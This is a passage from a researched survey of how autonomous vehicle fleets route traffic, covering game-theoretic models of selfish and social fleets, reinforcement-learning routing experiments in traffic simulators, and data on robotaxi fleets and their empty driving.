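Battifarano and Qian also calculate the size of the smallest selfish fleet that could bring traffic to the system optimum. They prove that this fleet can't be smaller than the smallest social fleet that could do the same, because its routes must be best for the fleet as well as for traffic as a whole.

On parallel roads, a selfish fleet reaches the optimum only when it carries all the traffic, unless user equilibrium is already optimal. A social fleet needs just 50% of the traffic in Pigou's example and 37.5% on the two commuter roads.

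For real networks, Battifarano and Qian find that a selfish fleet would need 33% of the traffic in Sioux Falls and 83% in Pittsburgh. Sharon and colleagues found that a social fleet would need 13% in Sioux Falls. In the Pittsburgh solution, fleet vehicles mostly use motorways and main roads, and most pairs of origin and destination have either only fleet vehicles or only human drivers.

A real operator would be unlikely to carry exactly those trips, so a fleet with the same share could leave traffic far from the optimum. A larger fleet doesn't necessarily improve traffic either. On roads S and H, traffic is optimal with no fleet and with a fleet of all 800 vehicles, but not with the fleet of 200.

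A fleet that reached the optimum this way would need no subsidy, because its controller would be choosing the best routes for its own vehicles. Battifarano and Qian suggest that ride-hailing companies and navigation apps might also route this way. Someone who makes many different trips could accept a slower route on some of them in return for a lower average travel time.

### Several operators

If several selfish fleets share the roads, each ignores the delay it causes the others. Suppose n fleets of equal size carry all the traffic in Pigou's example, and a share X of that traffic takes the fast road. Each fleet has X/n there, so one more vehicle adds X + X/n to its fleet's total travel time. Setting this equal to the slow road's travel time of 1 gives X = n/(n + 1). Total travel time for all traffic is 0.75 with one fleet, 0.78 with two and 0.81 with three.

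As the number of fleets grows, the total approaches 1, its value when all drivers choose for themselves. In 1985, Alain Haurie and Patrice Marcotte showed that the outcome of such games approaches user equilibrium as each player becomes negligibly small.

*Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (Roman and Turrini, 2021) extends the calculation to roads where travel time rises more steeply. If the fast road takes xᵖ hours, X = (n/(n + p))^(1/p). The table gives total travel time relative to the optimum.

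| Equal fleets | Fast road takes x hours | Fast road takes x⁴ hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.59 |
| No limit | 1.33 | 2.15 |

Two or three large operators would therefore waste much less time in this example than individual drivers do. Roman and Turrini present the formula as a bound for every network, but their argument doesn't establish this because it relies on a function that doesn't correctly measure every operator's incentive to change routes. If it did, all traffic would end up on Pigou's fast road, but in their own example with two operators only two thirds of it does.

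They also trained one, two or three learning controllers on a version of Braess's network where the best total is 150 and the worst is 200. The formula predicts about 156 for two controllers and 163 for three, and the trained controllers came close to the predictions.

The relative size of the fleets matters too. If one fleet has 20% of the traffic in Pigou's example and another has 80%, the small one sends all its vehicles down the fast road, just as individual drivers would. The large one sends half its vehicles down each road. The fast road then takes 36 minutes, so the small fleet's passengers travel for 36 minutes, while the large fleet's passengers average 48.

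Passengers who can choose will therefore move to the smaller fleet until the two are the same size, which raises total travel time from 0.76 to 0.78. Roman and Turrini conclude that free choice between operators leads to the division of traffic with the highest total travel time. If people could also drive themselves, they would have reason to leave both fleets, because with two equal fleets the fast road takes 40 minutes, while fleet passengers average almost 47.

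### Does it pay to commit first?

On the two commuter roads, a selfish operator gains nothing by predicting how human drivers will react to its routes, whatever its fleet size. With fewer than 500 vehicles, the operator could speed up A only by sending so many vehicles to B that it lost more than it gained. With more than 500, all human drivers are on A anyway and don't respond to small changes.

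*Analysis of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Paparella, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison for a fleet of robotaxis (driverless taxis) in a model of Sioux Falls. The robotaxis share the roads with private drivers who always take their fastest route. The operator minimises the time its vehicles spend carrying passengers plus the time they spend driving empty to the next passenger, multiplied by a weight. Some passengers are willing to share a ride.

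For the simultaneous game, Paparella and colleagues computed the fleet's best routes, then the private drivers' response, and repeated both steps until traffic settled. For the leader-follower game, they used an algorithm that estimates how private traffic would shift with each change in the fleet's routes. They report detailed figures for fleet shares of 10% and 90%, each with 10% or 90% of passengers willing to share. The fleet's total travel time differed by at most 0.17% between the two games, and the total for all traffic by at most 0.16%.

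They conclude that prediction does not substantially benefit the operator, but acknowledge that their algorithm may have found only a local optimum. Their figures give some reason to suspect this, because in the case with the largest difference the fleet apparently did slightly worse as a leader, even though a leader could have copied its routes from the simultaneous game. The result also covers only one small network, and Goldberg and Polpinit's examples show that a selfish leader can gain in others.

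Private drivers always had the shortest trips in this model. A larger fleet didn't always reduce travel times, even though one operator controlled it, because robotaxis add traffic when they drive empty between passengers.

### Offering each customer a travel time

Most of these models fix the size of each fleet, but a real operator has to attract customers. In *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) let travellers choose between several ride-hailing companies and their own cars, based on fares, travel times and waiting times. Each company maximises its profit. Its autonomous vehicles take the fastest route to a customer but may take a slower one, within a set limit, once the customer is on board. Hou and colleagues prove that such a market has an equilibrium under very general conditions.

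*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* considers a single operator that wants as many customers as possible. All cars can drive themselves, and each day people decide whether to drive or to let the fleet's controller choose the route. People who drive expect to spend t_min, the travel time on the fastest route. People who join the fleet get an average travel time T, which feels like γT. The discount factor γ is below 1 for people who like being driven, perhaps because they can work on the way, and above 1 for people who dislike it. People stay in the fleet if γT is no more than t_min.

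The operator can offer each customer a different average travel time, T. If two roads take 20 and 25 minutes, a customer offered 22 minutes takes the faster road on 60% of days. With two roads, the operator can keep any set of offers whose average equals the fleet's actual mean travel time.

With three or more roads, some sets of offers are impossible. Suppose the roads take 10, 20 and 30 minutes and carry a quarter, a half and a quarter of the customers. The operator can't offer 10 minutes to half the customers and 30 to the other half, because only a quarter of them can use the fast road each day. In general, for any k, the k shortest times offered must add up to at least the total travel time of the k fastest places on the roads.

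Individual offers can make the system optimum attractive to everyone. In one of the paper's examples, scaled here to minutes, road A takes 10 + 20q and road B takes 20 + 10q, where q is the fraction of traffic on that road. At user equilibrium, every trip takes 23.3 minutes. At the optimum, half the traffic uses A, which takes 20 minutes, and half uses B, which takes 25, for an average of 22.5.

If the operator routes everyone optimally and offers all its customers 22.5 minutes, anybody with a γ above 8/9 will leave and drive on A. But suppose half the customers have a γ of 1 and the other half 0.8 or less. The operator can always send the first group by A and the second by B. A 25-minute trip feels like 20 minutes or less to the second group, so nobody gains by leaving. This fills road B without payments or rotation, but the people who mind the trip least always get the slower road.

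The operator needs enough such people. A fixed routing plan can keep everyone only if the fleet's mean travel time is at most t_min multiplied by the average of 1/γ. If everyone has a γ of 1, the only fixed plan that keeps them all is the user equilibrium, so competition with independent driving removes the whole benefit of a coordinated fleet. No fixed plan can keep anyone with a γ above 1, because that person can always drive on the fastest road.

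### Congestion at random

An operator can win over even those people by making it impossible to know which road will be fastest. Suppose two identical roads each take 20 + 20q minutes, where q is the share of travellers on that road, so an even split gives everyone a 30-minute trip. Suppose also that 90% of travellers like being driven (γ = 0.7) and 10% dislike it (γ = 1.3).

Each day the operator picks one road at random and sends 90% of the traffic there. That road takes 38 minutes and the other takes 22. An independent driver doesn't know which road is which, so either choice takes 30 minutes on average. The operator always sends the reluctant 10% by the faster road.

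| Group | Trip in the fleet (min) | Feels like (min) | Expected trip if driving (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant, 10% | 22 | 28.6 | 30 |
| Enthusiastic, 90% | 38 | 26.6 | 30 |

Nobody has a reason to leave. Independent drivers' expected travel time is no higher than with an even split, but they can no longer avoid the congested road, and the operator can sell the ability to avoid it to the people who are hardest to win over. The malicious leader described earlier also congested one of two roads at random, but this operator does it only to gain customers.

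The average trip now takes 36.4 minutes, 21% longer than with an even split. The enthusiastic customers are worse off, since their trips feel like 26.6 minutes, compared with 21 in a fleet that split traffic evenly and did not serve the reluctant 10%. They stay because driving themselves would be even worse.

*Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* also describes how an operator could get there from a city with no fleet:

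1. The operator at first copies the routes human drivers would choose, and the enthusiastic 90% join.
2. It then sends its whole fleet down one randomly chosen road each day. The remaining drivers, who can't predict which, split evenly. The roads take 39 and 21 minutes, which feels like 27.3 minutes to the fleet's customers, so they stay.
3. It offers the remaining drivers trips of no more than 22 minutes, and they gradually join too.
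4. With all the traffic under its control, it looks for a cheaper routing plan that still keeps everyone.

The paper leaves the last step open, but in this example the operator could shorten the average trip to 34.9 minutes by sending only 85% of the traffic down the congested road.

#### Two peaks

Travel times on an ordinary road usually vary around a single peak, with a long tail of slow days. Random switching produces two peaks, one for days when the road is nearly clear and one for days when it is heavily congested.

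This makes it hard to arrive on time. Suppose arriving a minute late is as bad as two extra minutes of travel, and arriving a minute early is as bad as one. If trips take 22 minutes on half of all days and 38 on the others, an independent driver does best to leave 38 minutes ahead every day. The average trip takes 30 minutes, but the driver arrives 16 minutes early half the time, which adds the equivalent of 8 minutes on average and makes driving as bad as a predictable 38-minute trip.

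Occasional disruption doesn't have this effect. With these costs, planning for the slow trip makes sense only if it happens on more than a third of days. If it happens on one day in ten, the driver should leave 22 minutes ahead and accept being late sometimes.

The fleet's customers avoid the problem, because the operator knows how long each trip will take and can pick them up at the right time. This gives the operator more power over people who have to be punctual, but it also needs less congestion to keep them as customers. If 70% of the traffic takes one road and 30% the other, the trips take 34 and 26 minutes. For an independent driver, this is as bad as a predictable 34 minutes. A 26-minute trip in the fleet feels like 33.8 minutes to reluctant customers, so even they stay. The average trip takes 31.6 minutes, only 5% longer than with an even split.

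#### What the strategy depends on

These results show that the strategy is possible in small examples, and they depend heavily on several of the assumptions. The paper presents them as strong evidence that collective routing in a free market may harm society, which is a stronger claim than they support.

The fleet can keep its members only if independent drivers don't know which road is congested when they set out. With reliable live traffic information, somebody who left the fleet could take the clear road in 22 minutes, which is better than what the fleet offers either group, so everyone would have a reason to leave. Real navigation apps can't warn the first drivers of the morning about congestion that hasn't formed yet, but they could warn most later drivers.

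The model also restricts self-driving mode to people who accept the fleet's routes. If the enthusiastic customers could choose their own road and still let the car drive, their trips would average 30 minutes and feel like 21, well below the 26.6 minutes in the fleet. A second operator could win them over by offering that choice. The strategy therefore works only if a single operator faces no serious competition, except from people who drive themselves.

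Switching between the fleet and independent driving is as easy as pressing a button in one's own car, so the operator can gain and lose customers easily. If people had to buy a different car or subscribe for half a year, the operator would grow more slowly but could treat existing customers worse before they left. The operator also needs to know each person's γ, which it would have to estimate from their behaviour.

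The examples have one origin, one destination and separate parallel roads. In a connected network, drivers who ran into congestion could turn off, so the operator would have to congest many roads to leave them no good alternative. That would also delay people travelling between other places, including some of the operator's customers. The paper conjectures that the same effects would appear in realistic networks, but doesn't test this.

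Cost may be the strongest reason to doubt that an operator would go this far. If a fleet carries 90 of 100 travelers and splits traffic evenly, it needs 2,700 minutes of vehicle time. Winning the other 10 by sending 90% of the traffic down one road raises the total to 3,640 minutes. That is 94 extra minutes per new customer, compared with 30 for an ordinary trip. This might not matter to a company that sells routing software for other people's cars, but a robotaxi operator that pays for its own vehicles would probably rather lose the customers. With the milder 70/30 split, which works on people who need to be punctual, the extra time falls to 46 minutes.

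A city might also notice the pattern and forbid it. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* studies whether traffic counts could reveal how a fleet routes its vehicles.

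## Fleets that learn their routes by trial and error

An operator without a reliable traffic model could let its vehicles learn good routes from experience. Most of the controllers described so far calculate routes from travel-time functions and a forecast of human traffic, but a learning vehicle needs neither. It tries a route, records how long the trip took and adjusts its next choice.

Computer scientists call learning by trial and error "reinforcement learning", or "multi-agent reinforcement learning" when many vehicles learn at once on the same roads. In most experiments with such fleets, no controller assigns routes. The operator decides what counts as a good result, and each vehicle develops its own rule for choosing a route.

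### A day in the simulation

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRL*, describe the software behind much of this research. It connects learning algorithms to SUMO, a traffic simulator that moves each vehicle through the streets individually. Every vehicle makes the same trip at the same time each day and has a short list of possible routes. A simulated day runs as follows:

1. Before leaving, an autonomous vehicle receives an observation, typically the routes that earlier vehicles took that day.
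2. It picks a route and keeps to it until it arrives.
3. SUMO works out everyone's travel time.
4. The vehicle receives a reward, such as minus its own travel time, and updates its rule for choosing.

As in the simulation by Jamróz and colleagues, all the drivers are human until their choices settle, and then some of them switch to autonomous vehicles that differ only in how they choose routes. These vehicles start learning from scratch.

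In the simplest method, a vehicle keeps an estimate Q of the reward for each route. After a trip with reward r, it updates the estimate for the route it took:

Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

The learning rate η sets how strongly the vehicle reacts, like the 20% weight that the simulated human drivers described earlier gave to each new travel time. The vehicle usually picks the route with the best estimate but sometimes picks one at random, because it would otherwise never notice that another route had improved.

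Deep Q-learning replaces the list of estimates with a neural network that also uses the observation. Other methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, directly adjust the probability of choosing each route. Vehicles can learn independently, as in IQL and IPPO, or pool information during training and then choose separately, as in MAPPO and QMIX.

### One learner, then ten

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, tried these methods on a very easy problem. Twenty-two drivers travel between the same two points by one of two roads. Where the roads meet, traffic on the shorter road has to give way to traffic on the longer one. Trips average 53 seconds if everyone takes the shorter road and 66 seconds if everyone takes the longer road. Both states are user equilibria, the slower one because a driver who tried the shorter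 road alone would have to wait for the others to pass.

When one driver in the faster state switched to an autonomous vehicle, every algorithm tested soon found the short road, and the other drivers were barely affected. When ten vehicles learned at once for 8,000 days, only IPPO and MAPPO found the short road. The other five algorithms never settled, and their vehicles were still choosing more or less at random at the end. The table shows mean trip times in seconds after training, first with human drivers who never change route and then with human drivers who switch roads with a probability of 10%.

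| Algorithm | Fleet, humans fixed | Humans, humans fixed | Fleet, humans switching | Humans, humans switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 57 | 51 | 66 | 78 |
| IPPO | 59 | 56 | 65 | 74 |
| The other five | 68–72 | 66–72 | 68–72 | 63–72 |

IPPO and MAPPO needed about 6,000 days, or 16 years of daily commuting. Over the whole experiment, the average human driver lost about 12 hours with these two algorithms and 33 to 36 hours with the others. That is 5 to 16 seconds a day on a trip that normally takes less than a minute. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learners.

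When human drivers sometimes switched roads at random, IPPO and MAPPO moved the fleet to the priority road, and human drivers had longer trips than under the algorithms that never settled. Random switching is a crude model of how people adapt, and it keeps putting vehicles on the priority road, which makes the short road less attractive.

Psarou and colleagues also tested central coordination and report that it sometimes speeds up learning. These results are hard to trust because one mean trip time is 39.5 seconds, well below the 53 seconds that should be the minimum.

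An operator could avoid most of this trouble by training its vehicles in a simulator before they drive on real roads, though Psarou and colleagues argue that no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough. An operator could also start each vehicle on the route of the driver it replaced, which in this network would have been the best choice from the first day, so the experiment is better evidence against learning from scratch than against autonomous fleets.

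### Why learning together is unstable

A vehicle that learns alone faces much the same traffic every day, but when many vehicles learn together, each one's results depend on which routes the others are trying.

*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), uses the same two-road network and measures how much vehicles delay each other. In one case, a single vehicle on the priority road delayed a vehicle on the short road by 21 seconds. The short road therefore seems slow to the learners until nearly all of them use it. If ten learners choose at random, a vehicle that tries the short road finds the other nine there on only one day in 512.

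Learners can also overreact. In *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), drivers gradually become more likely to take whichever of two roads has been faster. As the number of drivers grows, the difference in travel time gets larger and drivers react more strongly to it. Traffic starts to swing between the roads, first in a regular cycle and eventually chaotically. The average number of vehicles on each road still matches the user equilibrium exactly.

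Drivers can waste a lot of time without changing that average. On the two commuter roads from earlier, 750 of the 1,000 drivers take road A at user equilibrium and every trip lasts 17.5 minutes. If all 1,000 took A on three days out of four and B on the fourth, A would still carry 750 vehicles on average, but the mean trip would take 21.25 minutes.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues proved in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) that a much wider class of learning rules has the same problem. At any fixed learning rate, traffic becomes unstable once there are enough drivers, unless the two roads are perfectly symmetric. A lower learning rate can keep a given amount of traffic stable, but the vehicles then take longer to find good routes.

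Instability can occasionally shorten trips. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated learners on a version of Braess's network where trips take 2 units of time at user equilibrium and 1.5 at the system optimum. When the learners reacted quickly to their own trips and slowly to information about other routes, traffic kept jumping towards the optimum and then drifting back, and trips were shorter on average than at equilibrium.

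But each learner could gain by doing the opposite, reacting more slowly to its own trips and more quickly to the other information. When designers chose these settings separately for their own vehicles, most of the benefit disappeared. A single operator could impose the helpful settings on its whole fleet, but its passengers might dislike the unpredictable trips.

### Learning against human drivers on real streets

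*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is a benchmark for these algorithms. It contains the street networks of 28 areas around Paris and of the German city of Ingolstadt, with realistic trips for each. The reported results cover three of the networks, with 222 vehicles in Saint-Arnoult, 523 in Provins and 1,035 in Ingolstadt. In each, 40% of drivers switched to autonomous vehicles, which trained for 6,000 days with one of four algorithms while the human drivers kept their habits.

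The table shows the fleet's mean trip in minutes, using the best of three runs for each algorithm.

| How the fleet chose routes | Saint-Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fleet, all drivers human | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Fastest route on empty roads | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Best learning algorithm | 3.12 | 2.92 | 4.55 |
| At random | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

QMIX was the only learning algorithm that did better than human drivers, and it did so only in Saint-Arnoult, the smallest network, in two runs out of three. In all three networks, the best learning algorithm did worse than a simple rule that takes whichever route would be fastest on empty roads. Several algorithms did about as well as choosing routes at random. Training QMIX for 20,000 days instead of 6,000 did not improve its results. When every driver in Saint-Arnoult switched to an autonomous vehicle, the simple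 rule again beat all four algorithms.

Even in the successful case, it is doubtful that the fleet benefited from learning. Akman and colleagues compare the fleet's mean travel time with the mean for all drivers before the switch, but the fleet may happen to make shorter trips than average. Total travel time in Saint-Arnoult rose by about 1.6% under QMIX.

A QMIX training run in simulated Ingolstadt took about 150 hours of computing. During training, the average trip was 1.2 minutes longer than before, and human drivers' trips were 0.67 minutes longer. These delays are harmless in a simulator, but on public roads they would affect real people, so operators should not train vehicles from scratch there.

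### Six rewards for the same vehicles

An operator can change how its vehicles behave by changing the reward. Akman and colleagues tested six rewards in the small Hungarian town mentioned earlier, where 377 of 1,200 drivers switched to autonomous vehicles. Each vehicle had its own neural network. Unlike in URB, human drivers resumed learning for the last 2,000 days. The table compares trips at the end with trips before the switch.

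| What each vehicle tries to do | Fleet trips | Human trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip | 4.57% faster | 0.70% slower | 0.96% faster |
| Shorten its own trip and the fleet's average | 4.28% faster | 0.71% slower | 0.86% faster |
| Shorten its own trip and lengthen human trips | 4.59% faster | 0.75% slower | 0.93% faster |
| Shorten its own trip and everyone's average | 4.21% faster | 0.66% slower | 0.87% faster |
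| Shorten everyone's average | 23.06% slower | 0.27% faster | 7.06% slower |
| Lengthen human trips | 36.29% slower | 5.43% slower | 15.12% slower |

The first four rewards produce nearly the same result because they all give other people's travel time little or no weight. Suppose a vehicle's reward gives equal weight to its own travel time and to the average of 200 vehicles. Delaying one other vehicle by a minute raises that average by only 1/200 of a minute, so a minute of someone else's time counts about 1/200 as much as a minute of the vehicle's own.

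The fifth reward, which corresponds to the social objective, should have made traffic faster but made it 7% slower. The vehicles probably couldn't learn which of their choices helped. If one vehicle's better route saved everyone a combined 30 seconds, the average of 200 trips would improve by 0.15 seconds, and hundreds of other vehicles trying out routes could easily hide that change.

Fleets that tried to lengthen human trips used the longest route more than other fleets did. That route has priority at a junction near the destination, so traffic on it can delay drivers on the other routes. These fleets did more harm once human drivers began to adapt. However, this strategy doesn't always slow the fleet so much. In a RouteRL example with 100 drivers on a small network in Cologne, 40 malicious vehicles made human trips longer and their own shorter.

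### Removing a vehicle to measure its effect

A better social reward would separate one vehicle's effect on traffic from everything else that happened that day. Researchers can do this in a simulator by running the day again without the vehicle while all the others keep their routes. The reward is then

r = −(own travel time) − β·(delay to others)

where the delay to others is their total travel time with the vehicle present minus their total without it. The weight β is unrelated to the β in the logit model.

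Suppose a vehicle can take a main road in 300 seconds and delay others by a total of 40 seconds, or take a side street in 310 seconds and delay them by 5. With β = 0.1, the weighted total is 300 + 0.1 × 40 = 304 seconds for the main road and 310 + 0.1 × 5 = 310.5 for the side street, so the vehicle stays on the main road. It would choose the side street only if β were above about 0.29.

With β = 1, a vehicle earns the most reward by choosing the route that minimises everyone's total travel time. The total in the rerun without the vehicle is the same whichever route it took, so its choice affects only the total with the vehicle present.

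Psarou and colleagues first tested a version of this reward on the network with 22 drivers. The short road there is best both for each vehicle and for traffic as a whole, so the reward could help only by making that road easier for the vehicles to find. With MAPPO, fleet trips fell from 62 to 58 seconds and human trips from 64 to 51.

They then tried it in Saint-Arnoult with 111 vehicles, 10 of them autonomous. Total travel time fell by 5 seconds out of 27,494, or 0.02%. Six of the ten autonomous vehicles had shorter trips than with a selfish reward, but one vehicle accounted for almost all of the fleet's net saving.

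#### The larger test in Ingolstadt

In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou and colleagues used the Ingolstadt network with 1,035 vehicles. After 300 days of human learning, 40% of drivers switched to autonomous vehicles, which trained for 10,000 days with REINFORCE. The results below cover 100 further days without learning. They are averages of three runs, and the number after each ± sign is the standard deviation between runs.

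| Reward | Human trips | Fleet trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | 1.66% slower (±0.19) | 3.74% faster (±0.75) | 0.50% faster (±0.41) |
| β = 0.1 | 1.06% slower (±0.17) | 3.79% faster (±0.71) | 0.88% faster (±0.39) |

The reward reduced the harm to human drivers by about a third, a large difference compared with the spread between runs. If trips averaged 4.2 minutes, as they did in URB, the reward saved each human driver about 1.5 seconds per trip. Their trips were still longer than before the fleet arrived.

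Psarou and colleagues also conclude that autonomous vehicles do better when they consider others. The difference is only 0.05 percentage points, while results vary by more than 0.7 points between runs, so these figures don't support that conclusion. At most, they suggest that a small concern for others does the fleet little harm. Even the improvement for all traffic is only about as large as the variation between runs.

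Raising the weight β from 0.1 to 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 points, but it cut the fleet's gain by 1.3 points and left traffic as a whole slightly slower than with selfish vehicles. In Provins, total travel time increased at β = 1.

This is odd, because β = 1 is the weight that matches the social objective. Social routing can backfire when human drivers reroute, as in the earlier examples, but here the human drivers kept their old habits throughout training and testing. The learning itself is a more likely cause. Removing one vehicle can change which others catch a green light, and these small chance effects add up over a thousand trips. A larger β gives more weight to this noise as well as to real delays. The vehicles may also have settled on a poor combination of routes that none of them could improve alone.

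The selfish fleet in the later study succeeded even though none of the algorithms in URB beat human drivers in the same network with the same fleet share. The later study uses a different algorithm and trains it for longer, but two other changes may explain more of the difference. The human drivers in URB always take the route they expect to be fastest, while those in the later study choose partly at random, which leaves a fleet more to exploit. The later study also gives autonomous vehicles an estimate of the current travel time on each route, based on vehicles that left earlier.

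### Rewarding only the most influential vehicles

Measuring each vehicle's effect takes one extra simulation per vehicle per day. Training the 414 autonomous vehicles in Ingolstadt for 10,000 days required about 4.1 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried giving the social reward only to the vehicles whose choices matter most, while the rest stayed selfish.

To find them, they simulated 800,000 combinations of route choices. For each of a vehicle's routes, they averaged the total travel time over the days when it took that route. A vehicle got a high influence score if these averages differed widely.

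The table shows the results with β = 0.1. The last column includes the 800,000 simulations needed to calculate the scores.

| Vehicles with the social reward | Human trips | Those vehicles' trips | Rest of the fleet | Extra simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.66% slower | – | 3.74% faster | None |
| Top 10% | 1.50% slower | 0.18% slower | 4.21% faster | 1.2 million |
| Random 10% | 1.60% slower | 3.45% faster | 3.78% faster | 0.4 million |
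| Top 40% | 1.25% slower | 3.30% faster | 4.10% faster | 2.5 million |
| Top 50% | 1.17% slower | 3.51% faster | 4.05% faster | 2.9 million |
| All | 1.06% slower | 3.79% faster | – | 4.1 million |

Rewarding the top 40% achieved about two thirds of the full benefit to human drivers with 40% fewer extra simulations. Rewarding the top 10% achieved about a quarter of the full benefit, slightly more than rewarding a random 10%, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

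With the top 10%, about 41 vehicles ended up with slightly longer trips than before the switch, while the rest of the fleet gained more than 4%, a larger benefit than human drivers got. Part of the gap may reflect where these vehicles were going rather than their reward, since Psarou and colleagues don't report how the same vehicles did when the whole fleet was selfish. Still, an operator that used this method would have to explain to some passengers why their vehicles, and not others, were trained to account for other travelers.

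An operator could rotate the duty, but only among vehicles with similar influence. A randomly chosen vehicle needs only a small reward because it gives up little, but for the same reason it doesn't help other people much.

### What a better test would include

The simplest comparison to add would be a fleet that doesn't learn. Autonomous vehicles in the later Ingolstadt study have information about current traffic that human drivers lack, so they might achieve much of the same gain by taking whichever route is currently fastest, as a navigation app would suggest. URB includes simple comparisons of this kind, and they completely changed the interpretation of its results.

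Experiments should also let human drivers keep learning after the fleet arrives. If the Ingolstadt drivers had done so, those whose usual routes had slowed down might have switched to others, which could have reduced both their losses and the fleet's gain. The six-reward experiment did let drivers keep learning, but only from their own trips, without navigation apps.

More runs would help, because the effects are small. A test should also compare each vehicle with its own earlier trips, as the later Ingolstadt study does, rather than with the average of all drivers. Passengers care about their own trip, and the results for the top 10% show how much a fleet average can hide.

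So far, the vehicles have been trained and tested under almost identical conditions. Akman and colleagues acknowledge that URB keeps trips and departure times fixed, allows no rerouting during a trip and includes only one fleet. A tougher evaluation would train a fleet on some days and test it on others with different trips, a closed road or a competing fleet. It could also use a second simulator with different assumptions about human drivers, since a fleet that has learned to exploit the habits of simulated drivers may do badly among real ones.

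Finally, a test should count the time people lose while the vehicles are learning. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) proposes the price of learning, which is the expected total travel time on a given day divided by the total at the system optimum. Researchers can calculate it for every day of training instead of only for the final state.

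They applied it to simulated commuters on networks that had just gained a new link, including a simplified Amsterdam metro. Those who learned faster often took most of the benefit before the others had adapted. A fleet that could retrain overnight in a simulator would have the same advantage over drivers who need weeks to notice that a route has changed, and would regain it every time the roads changed.

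## Robotaxi fleets in cities, and how their routing could be checked and regulated

Robotaxi services run the largest autonomous fleets that carry passengers on public roads. Waymo, the American market leader, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026.

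The Chinese company Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Its rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries at the end of July, according to *小马智行* (2026), from the business news site 虎嗅网. Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that Apollo Go's cars drove about 21 million miles autonomously in the third quarter.

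These fleets are still a tiny part of traffic. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the same quarter. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so this is roughly 0.04% of the state's traffic. The share is higher where the cars operate, but they are spread thinly even there. Bloomberg's city figures, cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), imply about four Waymo cars per square mile of service area around San Francisco and seven or eight in Los Angeles. Driverless cars made only a fraction of the state's taxi trips in figures up to September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*.

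No operator or city appears to route robotaxis for the benefit of all traffic. The closest precedent is Google's experiment with navigation app users in ten US cities. Alphabet owns both Google and Waymo, so it could presumably try something similar with Waymo's cars. At present fleet sizes, though, how far robotaxis drive probably matters more to other people than which routes they take.

### Empty driving in California

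California requires companies that carry passengers in autonomous vehicles to file quarterly reports with the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, May 2026) uses these reports to calculate how far Waymo's cars drive without passengers. From August 2023 to December 2025, the cars completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles. They had a passenger on board for only 53.6% of that distance.

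The share of driving done with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, then levelled off. Empty driving per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8, probably because a larger fleet usually has a car closer to the next customer. The share of driving done while waiting for a request shows no clear trend. Abdelhalim told Smith (2026), in *Why, Robot*, that robotaxis have to spread out across the city from depots, whereas Uber and Lyft drivers start from home and are already spread out.

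More recent figures from Hubbard are worse, with 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California driven without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. Total distance rose by 18%, and more than four fifths of the extra driving was empty, while the number of rides fell by 3%. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or cars may have been preparing to serve new areas. Another possible cause is that Waymo kept its cars off motorways for more than two months and returned to them only gradually from the end of July. Hubbard cautions that the data can't show which explanation is right.

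At that rate, a robotaxi drives 0.92 miles empty for every mile with a passenger. Somebody who takes one instead of driving their own car therefore nearly doubles the miles driven for the trip. The increase is much smaller for people who would otherwise have used Uber or Lyft, because conventional ride-hailing cars already drive more than 40% of their miles without a passenger, according to an estimate Abdelhalim cites.

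All of these figures measure distance. They don't show how much the empty cars delay anyone else, which depends on where and when the cars drive.

### What models predict

Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington combined 195 estimates from 26 articles and found that automated vehicles would increase the total distance driven in US cities by an average of 5.95%. The increase was smaller for shared vehicles than for private ones. Nordqvist (2026), in *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*, stresses that this average does not measure the effect of today's robotaxis.

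The same increase in distance driven can cause much more delay on a more congested road. Under the BPR formula, 5.95% more traffic makes trips take 3.4% longer on a road at capacity, but 18% longer on a road with traffic at twice its capacity.

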